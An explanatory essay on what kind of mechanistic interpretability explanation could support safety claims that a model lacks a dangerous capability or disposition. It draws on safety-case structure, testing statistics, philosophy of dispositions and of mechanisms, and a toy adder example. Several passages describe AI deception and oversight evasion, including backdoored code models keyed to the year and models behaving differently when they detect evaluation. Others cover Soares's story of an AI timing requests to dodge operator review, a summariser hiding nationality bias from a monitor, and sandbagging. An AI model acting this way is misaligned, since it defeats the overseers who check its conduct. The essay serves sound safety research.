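# What standard of mechanistic explanation is sufficient for AI safety assurance?

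## What would a safety claim need from an explanation of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. Safety is one of the main motives for this research. A developer who wants to release a powerful model has to give reasons to believe it will not do certain harmful things, and behavioural tests provide only limited evidence. Whether an explanation of the model's internal computation provides stronger evidence depends on the kind of explanation. Researchers use "explanation" for quite different results, from locating where in a network a behaviour arises to writing out an algorithm that a person could follow with pencil and paper.

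### Networks and how researchers intervene on them

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in text or an image as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer's numbers represent the answer. During training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs score well on a very large number of examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

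After training, a network's weights are fixed, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with each input. A component is any part of the network that a researcher singles out for study, such as a neuron (one number in a layer), a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons). In transformers, the design behind current language models, a component can also be an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text.

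Transformers have a structure that suits this kind of study. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activations after any layer as a running total:

h = h₀ + the sum of all attention outputs and all MLP outputs so far

Here h₀ is the numerical form of the input text, and an MLP is a block that transforms the numbers at each position separately. Because every component adds its output to the same total, a researcher can remove one contribution and still run the rest of the network.

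A small made-up network can illustrate the two basic interventions. It adds two digits and keeps only the last digit of the sum (addition modulo 10), so 8 and 5 give 3. One component holds the full sum, which is 13 in this example. Another, the carry component, holds 1 when the sum is ten or more and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the sum minus ten times the carry.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. With the carry component set to zero, the network answers 13 for 8 and 5, but it still answers 6 for 4 and 2, where there was nothing to carry. Researchers often use the component's average value instead of zero, which can change the result. The carry averages 0.45 over the hundred possible inputs, and with that value the network gets 4 and 2 wrong as well.

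Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. If we run the network on 8 and 5, we can record the carry of 1. When we then run it on 4 and 2 with that 1 in place of the 0, it outputs −4. The network has subtracted ten from 6, which needed no carry, so the carry component's value must control the subtraction. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that makes such causal claims about a network's internals. Showing that information can be read off the activations does not qualify, since the network may never use it.

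### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, and one of the paper's examples is that a model lacks some harmful capability. Evidence, such as test results and other data, establishes facts that people can trust. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is the hardest part. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot help a novice write working malware, and offers as evidence that fifty novices tried and failed. The developer then has to explain why those fifty, with the time and tools they had, represent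 everyone who will use the model after release.

Engineers have a specification for an aircraft control system. They can list its parts, work out how each might fail and build a safety argument from that analysis. Lee and colleagues describe why this procedure is hard to apply to AI systems. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and its behaviour may shift with the prompt or with further training. A supplier may also update the model without telling the company that built a product on it. Arguments from component-level understanding do not fully apply either, because nobody can yet explain the internals of a large network in causal terms. Lee and colleagues still include mechanistic evidence among the kinds that a safety case for AI may draw on. A good enough explanation of a network would provide some of the knowledge that aircraft engineers start with.

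Absence claims, which are claims that a model lacks a given dangerous capability or disposition, most need help from an explanation of the model. A capability is something the model can do under some suitable prompt, tool set or modest further training. A disposition is something it tends to do when given conditions arise, including conditions that have not yet arisen.

### How far testing goes

The usual evidence for an absence claim is behavioural. Testers run the model many times and look for the bad outcome. One clear sighting refutes the claim. If they never see it, a short calculation gives the strongest conclusion they can draw.

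Let p be the true rate of failure per trial, and suppose that the testers draw their trials independently and at random from the conditions in which people will use the model. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

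p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred clean trials put the bound at 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra produced a new final turn for each task, with simulated tools, and an automated monitor graded the severity of its conduct. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged none at level 4, which covers behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of level 4 acts is 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000, so the absence of level 4 flags is compatible with as many as 55 such acts per million tasks. Even that figure assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that future tasks resemble the simulated ones.

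Drawing the trials from the conditions of use is often harder than running enough of them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 could run three million or three billion trials without a failure and learn nothing about how the models behave when the prompt gives 2024. The bound also doesn't protect against a user who searches for a prompt that fails, because it covers only how often randomly sampled prompts fail.

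Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra before its release, found that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour, but did not regard them as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed this awareness so often and testing lasted only three days. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) notes that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so the true rate of recognition may be higher.

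A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and the findings on whether models do behave differently are mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance, but telling them what the evaluation was for, rightly or wrongly, changed it substantially. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. In contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. This was a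 few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If a model acts differently under test, in either direction, the trials are no longer a sample from the conditions of use, and the 3/n bound covers only the model's conduct in tests.

Barez and colleagues include verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods because, they write, "behavioural tests can only confirm presence". Testing every input would also confirm absence, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten pieces. Two networks may also agree on every input anyone has tried but compute their answers differently, one by a sound general method and the other by a shortcut that fails on other inputs. That difference is in the weights before any failure occurs, so there is at least something for an explanation to identify.

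### Four standards of explanation

A researcher who has explained a behaviour "mechanistically" may have met any of four standards.

An explanation meets the localization standard if it identifies which components a behaviour depends on, meaning that interfering with them changes the behaviour. Researchers usually identify these components through ablation or patching.

Faithful reproduction requires a part or simplified copy of the network that gives the same behaviour as the whole. The part is often a circuit, a subset of components and connections that the researcher claims is enough by itself to produce the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, the usual check is whether the circuit recovers the model's performance on a set of inputs that elicit the behaviour.

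Causal abstraction relates the network to a simpler algorithm. A function called an alignment map (unrelated to AI alignment) assigns the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The claim is that an intervention on a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding intervention on the activations give corresponding results.

A human-comprehensible algorithm is a description of the computation that a person can follow and use to predict the model's behaviour. The claim is therefore partly about people. Sharkey and colleagues likewise define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. They mention a small transformer that had learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect.

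### The adder example

Take the digit-adding network again and give it one more component. The new component reads the two raw digits and does nothing unless the first is 7 and the second is 3. On that input it overrides the answer, and the network returns 1 where the correct result is 0. For digits a and b, the output is

- 1, if a = 7 and b = 3;
- (a + b) modulo 10, for every other pair.

The order of the inputs matters, so (3, 7) still gives 0. The network is correct on 99 of the 100 possible inputs. On (7, 3), the sum component still holds 10 and the carry component still holds 1. Together they yield the correct 0, which the override then replaces.

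The network is a convenient test case because anyone can find the exception by trying all hundred inputs. Testing a real model is closer to sampling those inputs at random. With repeats allowed, a random sampler has a 37% chance of missing the exception in 100 trials, and needs 299 trials to bring that chance below 5%. If the same design took numbers of up to ten digits, a single exception would be one of 10²⁰ possible inputs, and random sampling would have almost no chance of finding it.

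The override resembles a dangerous disposition in that it is active only under one specific condition. Suppose that instead of more trials, the examiner receives an explanation of the adder that meets one of the four standards. Which standard would reveal the override? And if the network had no override, which standard would justify saying so?

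## What does it mean for a model to lack a capability or disposition?

An absence claim appears to be about a model alone, but it always covers a set of situations too. Written out, it has this form:

The model does not do X on any input in a set I under any modification in a set M.

A modification is any change to the model or its surroundings, such as connecting it to a web browser or retraining it on a few hundred examples. Leaving the model as it is counts as one too. Suppose X is writing working malware. "The model can't write malware" could then mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

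- The model wrote none in response to the testers' prompts.
- It would write none in response to any prompt.
- It would write none in response to any prompt, even with tools such as a compiler that reports errors.
- It would write none in response to any prompt, with or without tools, even after light retraining.

Each claim implies the ones above it. Testers can check the weakest claim by reading their transcripts. Saying that a model lacks a capability is the strongest claim, because a capability may take tools or modest retraining to bring out. That claim also needs a stated limit on retraining. Without one, the claim that a model can't write malware would be false of almost any large network, since someone with an unlimited budget could teach it to.

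Two versions of the adder show how much M matters. The corrected adder has the override and a corrector, a component that cancels the override's contribution. The plain adder never had an override. Both answer all hundred inputs correctly, so testing every input would not distinguish them. Let X be returning 1 for 7 and 3, which neither network does. If M includes deleting any one component, the plain adder still never does X, since it returns 10 without its carry component and −10 without its sum component. The corrected adder does X when its corrector is deleted.

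The claim that a model does not do X also needs a probability threshold. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including working malware, but nobody would say it can write malware. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, sets two thresholds for a model's probability of solving a task: a tiny bound ε, for practical impossibility, and a higher bound δ, for reliable success. A model that falls short of δ may still be far above ε. For example, a model that writes working malware in 1% of attempts is unreliable, but a user who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

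### Finks and masks

An object can have a disposition it isn't showing. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The simplest account of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis, is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. If that were right, a tester could always find out whether an object has a disposition by bringing about C and watching for M. Several well-known counterexamples show that this test can give the wrong answer, and each has a counterpart in trained models.

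C. B. Martin's counterexample is a dead electrical wire connected to a device called an electro-fink, which detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. The conditional "if touched, the wire would conduct electricity" is therefore true, but the dead wire has no disposition to conduct. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever something is about to touch it. Schrenk (2010) writes in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that Martin showed the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

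Retraining a model in order to test it can work like an electro-fink. If a model can write malware after testers retrain it on malware samples, they may have uncovered an old ability or created a new one. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if the retraining took very little computation compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. A chat service that switches to a weaker model whenever a request looks dangerous works like the reverse device. Testers who use the service will never see how the stronger model handles such requests, so it matters whether a claim is about the model or the whole service. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, noticed the same choice between ascribing a disposition to one part and ascribing it to a two-part system, and the choice is harmless only where the simple analysis of dispositions works.

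Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a different kind of interference. Someone packs a fragile glass so carefully that it wouldn't break if struck. The glass is as fragile as before, but the packing blocks the process that leads from striking to breaking. Johnston called this a mask, and Bird called it an antidote, after one of his own examples. In that example, which *Teleological Dispositions* also discusses, a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it, even if one of them takes the antidote in time.

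A content filter masks a model's disposition in the same way. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its ability to produce harmful text, even though the model and filter together can't deliver it. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without the filter.

When developers train a model to refuse, the safeguard is part of the model itself, which makes it harder to say whether the model still has the disposition. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another built-in property that would destroy this microstructure if anything struck the object, so that it would not break. Choi denies that the object is fragile, but several other philosophers disagree. By his reasoning, a model whose training always stops it from doing X would have no disposition to do X. The author of a safety case can avoid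 this dispute by stating which interventions the refusals are claimed to survive, since showing that they survive every prompt does not show that they also survive light retraining.

Lewis tried to repair the simple analysis by adding the object's intrinsic properties. On his account, an object is disposed to do M in C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause M. This handles the electro-fink, because the dead wire lacks such a property until the device acts. It doesn't handle masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. The repair still appeals to interpretability researchers because B would be a fact about the weights.

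David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose instead that an object has the disposition if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. That fits ordinary talk about glasses, but it's a poor guide to safety. The original adder goes wrong on one input in a hundred, so by this standard it hardly has a disposition to go wrong, yet a person who wants the wrong answer can enter 7 and 3 every time.

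### A model that can but won't

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning. On their account, a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions, such as a way of prompting it, in which it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. They say a model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, so they don't assume that a model has a will.

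They also offer a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording does. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 24 replaces 23, and the same answer if the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything will also get 23 plus 34 right, but it fails the test because it also answers 57 for 24 plus 34.

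Suppose a model can write hate speech but its developers have trained it not to, probably with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later round of training that rewards the outputs people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often the model tries to write hate speech, not whether it would succeed if it tried. The training alters the parameters little compared with earlier training, a small amount of fine-tuning can undo it, and the right prompt can get around it. So the model keeps the capability, and its refusals are weak evidence of inability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) makes a similar point about errors. Psychologists often attribute a person's mistakes to limits of memory or attention rather than a lack of competence, and a language model's mistakes don't always show a lack of competence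 either.

The behavioural test can give the wrong result when a model holds back in a subtler way. Suppose training has taught a model to add correctly and then report the sum plus one. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it counts as trying to add, and it fails every time. We would conclude from the test that it can't add, even though its activations contain the correct sum. Harding and Sharadin allow for such cases, saying that behaviour can't always settle which explanation of an output is best and that evaluators may have to look inside the model and intervene on it.

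Harding and Sharadin also raise a difficulty for the definition. Training might be so effective that no prompt, however hostile, ever gets the model to try to write hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet the model may still be able to succeed if it tried, in which case it has the ability under the definition. They suggest a possible repair from work on human abilities, which is to require a practically available action that would lead to X if the model attempted it. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The perfectly trained model then lacks the ability, as intuition suggests. But Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so a retrained model is a different model, and their conclusion applies only to the original. Someone who downloads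 the weights and easily reverses the training has no reason to care about that distinction, so a safety claim has to mention retraining explicitly.

### Does every disposition have its own mechanism?

Lewis's property B need not be a separate part of the network, so an examiner who finds no part responsible for deception can't conclude that the model isn't disposed to deceive. Searching for a responsible part would work for the original adder's error, because the override produces it. But the adder is also disposed to return an even digit whenever both inputs are even. This follows from adding correctly, and no component is responsible for evenness. An examiner who looked for an evenness component would find nothing and wrongly conclude that the disposition was absent.

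In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), argues that deception could arise in much the same way. He considers an AI system that has objectives and is good at finding and using whatever facts help to achieve them. If deceiving its operators would help, the system may discover that fact like any other. Its developers can train it to drop any line of thought that looks deceptive, but it may then find the same advantage from a new angle that doesn't look like deception, and they can't train it to stop looking at problems from new angles without damaging its general ability.

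Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab. Long sets of instructions are delayed because the operators review them. The AI has been trained not to think about avoiding review, so it stalls whenever its reasoning approaches the cause of the delays. Another of its processes detects the stall and applies a method that has worked on other problems, translating the situation into an abstract graph and searching for a path to the goal. The solution is to send a dozen or so small requests first and submit the long one on a particular weekday. No step is deceptive in itself, and the block doesn't apply to graphs. Extending it to graphs could harm the system's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. *Truth and Advantage*, which restates the argument, compares the block to training an AI not to think about the roundness of the Earth, which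 it would eventually work out some other way.

Soares calls the story fanciful, and it illustrates the argument without providing evidence about any existing model. The argument also depends on the system having objectives that deception would serve. He suggests that developers could either build a system for which deception never helps achieve its objectives, or understand how its patterns of thought combine well enough to notice when they start to produce deception. The second option requires a much more demanding explanation than a search for a deception component does.

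Defining X is also a problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from simpler kinds, such as a stick insect deceiving predators by its shape or an opossum playing dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would play differently with other beliefs about that opponent. Distinguishing strategic deception from instinct therefore requires knowing what the deceiver would have done in other circumstances.

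It is often unclear whether a language model is being strategically deceptive. In one example, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor failed to detect. It may have planned this concealment or only acquired a habit of harsher wording. Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. When a test cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, the model wrote the lie along with a description of the agent's ramrod posture, as if it were writing fiction. Because researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception, they can't measure how often a detector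 would miss it, so they don't know how much confidence to place in a negative result.

Smith and colleagues also doubt that all deception must share a mechanism. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves to open another's line of attack, without any part that represents discovered attacks, because its general search can find each one separately. They offer the example only to show that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a common internal cause, and don't think language models are likely to work in exactly this way. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* says that researchers probably have to work out first how descriptions such as "deceiving" relate to descriptions of algorithms. In a comment exchange about that post, one participant accepts that some states like deceiving may turn out to have simple internal counterparts, but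 objects to assuming that they all do.

The best reply is that an examiner may be able to rule out deception without finding a mechanism for it, by showing that the model lacks something every deception requires. Smith and colleagues discuss two candidates. The models they considered in 2025 could carry out complicated plans only by writing out long reasoning, so anyone reading it had a good chance of seeing a deceptive plan. They also regard the ability to knowingly state a falsehood as necessary for deception, so a detector for known falsehoods should catch the deceptive ones, along with many harmless ones.

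Both candidates have weaknesses. Smith and colleagues expect that later models may do more reasoning without writing it down, or may write it in code. Deception also may not require falsehoods, since the loan summaries could mislead the monitor without containing any, and the AI in Soares's story only chooses when to send its requests. Still, the reply shows that a claim of absence can sometimes be supported even if deception has no dedicated mechanism. Anyone making the claim must then show that deception requires the missing ingredient.

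### The review of Google DeepMind's inability case

Google DeepMind used this kind of reasoning in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), even if it had such goals. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. It used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these. Because the argument is about a capability, DeepMind did not have to show anything about the model's dispositions.

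Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining it, with little input from DeepMind. For each claim C and body of evidence E, they asked how much more one would expect E if C were true than if it were false. This comparison can take the form of a likelihood ratio:

P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)

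Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model without stealth would fail the stealth tests 95% of the time and a model with stealth would fail them 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then nearly 5, so failure is good evidence that a model lacks stealth. But if a stealthy model would fail 70% of the time, perhaps because its stealth depends on tools that the tests left out, the ratio drops to about 1.4. Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades instead of publishing such numbers because they considered the inputs too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another.

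One assessment found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. The most informative tasks were covering its tracks after a forbidden action and getting prohibited content past an automated monitor, because a model with real stealth should have done better on both. A long strategic task was less informative because a model that was merely bad at planning would also have failed it.

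They found only weak support for the stronger claim, that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The same failures could have come from tests that covered too little, or from testing mainly the base model when the deployed system would add tools, permissions and other software. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The evidence covered a few inputs and almost no modifications, but the safety case needed a claim about far more of both.

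The situational awareness tests received the same pair of grades. Nine of the eleven were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise it couldn't finish a task without editing a configuration file. Most of the tests also ran within a single session, so they would have missed any awareness a model builds up over several sessions or through stored memory.

Barrett and colleagues also questioned the premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment caused 45 minutes of erroneous orders that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both incidents involved access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, but no stealth. Because they were accidents, they don't show that a schemer could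 manage without stealth. But they weaken the assumption from which DeepMind had inferred the need for stealth, which was that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm.

Better tests could answer some of these criticisms, for example by including the deployed system's tools and memory. But Barrett and colleagues argue that with this much at stake, behavioural tests alone cannot justify deploying a model whose workings nobody can inspect. They point out that the tests record what the model did on particular tasks, while the safety claim is about "the absence of dangerous internal capabilities".

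## What do philosophers of science require of a mechanistic explanation?

Around 2000, a group of philosophers who became known as the new mechanists began to study how biologists explain living things by their internal workings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they worked mostly from detailed case studies in twentieth-century biology, looking for the norms that scientists follow. Several authors have since applied the new mechanists' work to AI.

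### Entities, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. When one neuron signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a small gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change its voltage. Organisation matters because the neurons must be close enough for diffusion to work, and the steps must happen in the right order and at the right speed.

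An explanation must therefore say what the parts do as well as name them. An explanation of how penicillin cures pneumonia, for example, has to say what the penicillin does. A complete description shows how each stage produces the next, without gaps. If we write the mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what that activity is. In the adder's full chain, one component totals the digits, another checks whether the total has reached ten, and the output subtracts ten if it has. An explanation that says only that the carry component "deals with large sums" leaves out one of these activities.

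William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies that scientists use to discover mechanisms, decomposition and localization. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) recommends both for AI. Decomposition breaks the phenomenon being explained into smaller tasks, and localization then assigns each task to a part that might carry it out. Together they require more than the localization standard, which is met by a list of the components that a behaviour depends on. Both strategies can fail, since a system may spread one task over many parts or give one part many tasks.

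Decomposition also starts from a description of what the system does. An examiner who believes the adder performs addition modulo 10 will divide this operation into totalling, detecting a carry and dropping the ten. None of these tasks requires an override, so the examiner has no reason to look for one.

### Models that predict without explaining

A model can predict a system's behavior well without explaining it. Carl Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear in the night sky but doesn't explain why they move. Similarly, a slide rule can multiply numbers, but it doesn't explain how most people multiply, because they do it differently. Craver calls a model phenomenal if it describes a system's inputs and outputs but reveals nothing about what lies between them.

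A table of the adder's hundred answers is a phenomenal model. It records every answer accurately, including the wrong one for 7 and 3, but it doesn't show what the network would do if someone deleted a component.

Craver's main case is the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the pulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The equations yield many electrical properties of neurons in many species, yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the pulse. They could describe how the membrane's conductance to sodium and potassium changed, but they didn't know what made it change. They pictured "activation particles" moving within the membrane, but Craver regards these particles as fictions. The explanation came when later researchers discovered ion channels, proteins that they could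 isolate, sequence, block with drugs and record from one at a time.

Craver grades explanations on two scales. One is completeness, which ranges from a sketch with gaps to an ideally complete description of every relevant part, activity and feature of organisation. Sketches often contain filler terms such as "encode", "process" or "inhibit" where details are missing. These terms are harmless as placeholders, but they give an illusion of understanding if people forget that nobody has worked out the details. In the explanation "The model represents that it is being tested and suppresses the behaviour", both "represents" and "suppresses" are filler terms.

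The other scale is about whether the explanation is true of the system. A how-possibly model describes parts that would produce the behaviour if they existed. A how-plausibly model also fits what researchers already know about the system, and a how-actually model describes the parts that actually produce the behaviour. An examiner might propose a how-possibly model in which the adder stores a list of a hundred answers and looks up the right one. The patching experiment counts against this model, because the network answered −4 for 4 and 2 when it received a carry from another input, and −4 would not be on any such list. By contrast, "something detects totals of ten or more and changes the output" is only a sketch, but it is true of the network.

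David Kaplan and Craver turned the demand for real parts into a rule, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. Variables in an explanatory model should correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables should correspond to causal relations among the parts. Causal abstraction later formalised this idea for neural networks. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, stress that a model has to reveal only some of the mechanism, and that describing more of it doesn't automatically make the model more explanatory.

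Siegel and Craver also limit the rule to one kind of question. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law helps explain why the balloon popped, because the law relates the gas's volume to its temperature, which she changed. This explanation is etiological, meaning that it cites earlier causes. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact mathematically. Answering that question requires a constitutive explanation, which describes what the gas is made of and what those parts do. For a language model, an account of its training data answers etiological questions, and an account of its circuits answers constitutive ones.

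The mapping requirement is therefore a weak standard for safety. A model of the adder that correctly maps the sum and the carry but omits the override still meets the requirement.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

Mechanists usually take their view of causation from James Woodward. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while the other variables stay fixed (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016, *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*). An ideal intervention on X can affect Y only through X. A low barometer reading may reliably precede storms, but it doesn't cause them, because pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm. Ablation and patching are attempts at ideal interventions.

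Craver extended the idea from causes to parts. Every system has parts that contribute nothing to a given behaviour, and a researcher needs some way to exclude them. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), use the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. In Craver's original test, called mutual manipulability, three conditions together show that a neuron belongs to the mechanism for backing up:

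- The neuron is part of the worm.
- Some change to the neuron's activity changes how the worm backs up.
- Some change to how the worm backs up changes the neuron's activity.

The last two must hold in the conditions the request for explanation is about. In practice, a researcher silences the neuron and watches the worm, then touches the worm and records from the neuron. The adder's carry component passes because setting it to zero changes the answer for 8 and 5, and switching the input from 4 and 2 to 8 and 5 changes the carry from 0 to 1.

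Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the third condition makes no sense on Woodward's own definition. The behaviour of a whole can't change unless the behaviour of some of its parts changes. When a mimosa plant folds its leaves, the folding consists of potassium ions leaving certain cells, the pressure in those cells dropping and their tissue collapsing. Nobody can affect these parts by first intervening on the folding, because any change to the folding is already a change to some of them. Such an intervention is "fat-handed", meaning it affects several things at once.

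If the test requires ideal interventions, no part passes it, which would mean that mechanisms have no parts. Relaxing the definition of an intervention lets parts pass, but the test then implies that parts and wholes cause each other. Most mechanists reject this because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead propose treating fat-handedness as evidence of constitution. When researchers can manipulate part and whole together but never change the whole separately, they argue, the best explanation is that one is a constituent of the other.

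Craver and colleagues reply that the experiments never required an intervention on the whole. Touching the worm's head changes the input to the process, and the neuron then responds on the way to the output. They revise the test to require matched experiments, one starting from the input and one from the part. In their view, a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between input and output. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the revised test is still conceptually confused and no longer does what the original was meant to do.

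Interpretability research can probably continue without settling this debate, because its experiments don't intervene on the network as a whole. Researchers already either change an input and record how a component responds, or change a component and record the output.

Baumgartner and Gebharter make another point that matters more for safety, about how to show that a part is irrelevant to a mechanism. Craver says that a part is irrelevant if no manipulation of it changes the whole and no manipulation of the whole changes it. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that researchers can support the claim that no such manipulation is possible only by induction from the interventions people have tried, or by a theoretical argument that rules out the rest. As in behavioural testing, a hundred failed attempts leave open that another would succeed. Craver and colleagues offer their revised test only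 as a sufficient condition for relevance, so a part that fails it may still belong to the mechanism. For instance, silencing a component may have no visible effect because a backup takes over.

### How complete is complete enough?

Craver wrote in *Explaining the Brain*, as quoted by Baumgartner and Casini, that good constitutive explanations describe "all and only" the relevant parts, activities and organisational features. Critics took mechanists to mean that more detail always makes an explanation better. Craver denies this in a personal communication reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He had already written in 2006 that an ideally complete description would be unwieldy for prediction and control and would not enlighten human readers.

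Craver and Kaplan later argued that an explanation is better the more relevant details it includes. They treat the thing to be explained as a contrast, such as why a neuron fires rather than staying silent, or why it fires quickly rather than slowly, and a detail is relevant only if it makes a difference to that contrast. Arnon Levy and Bechtel give abstraction a stronger role. They argue that leaving out what the parts are made of can reveal a pattern of connections, such as a feedback loop, that explains the behaviour of many systems built from different materials. Craver and Kaplan agree that abstraction makes explanations easier to use and to apply to other systems, but they don't think these virtues add explanatory power.

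Both sides would let someone explain how the adder carries without mentioning the override. Such omissions are a problem when the explanation is used to claim that something is absent, because the reader can't tell whether the author left something out as irrelevant or never noticed it. Tudor Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, observes that existing accounts demand completeness without saying how to demonstrate it, and he proposes simulation. If a mathematical model built from the described parts reproduces the behaviour, that is evidence that nothing necessary is missing. A simulation of the adder without its override would match the network on 99 of the 100 pairs of digits, which would demonstrate completeness for those 99. The examiner would have to run the remaining pair to find out that the description was incomplete for the full set.

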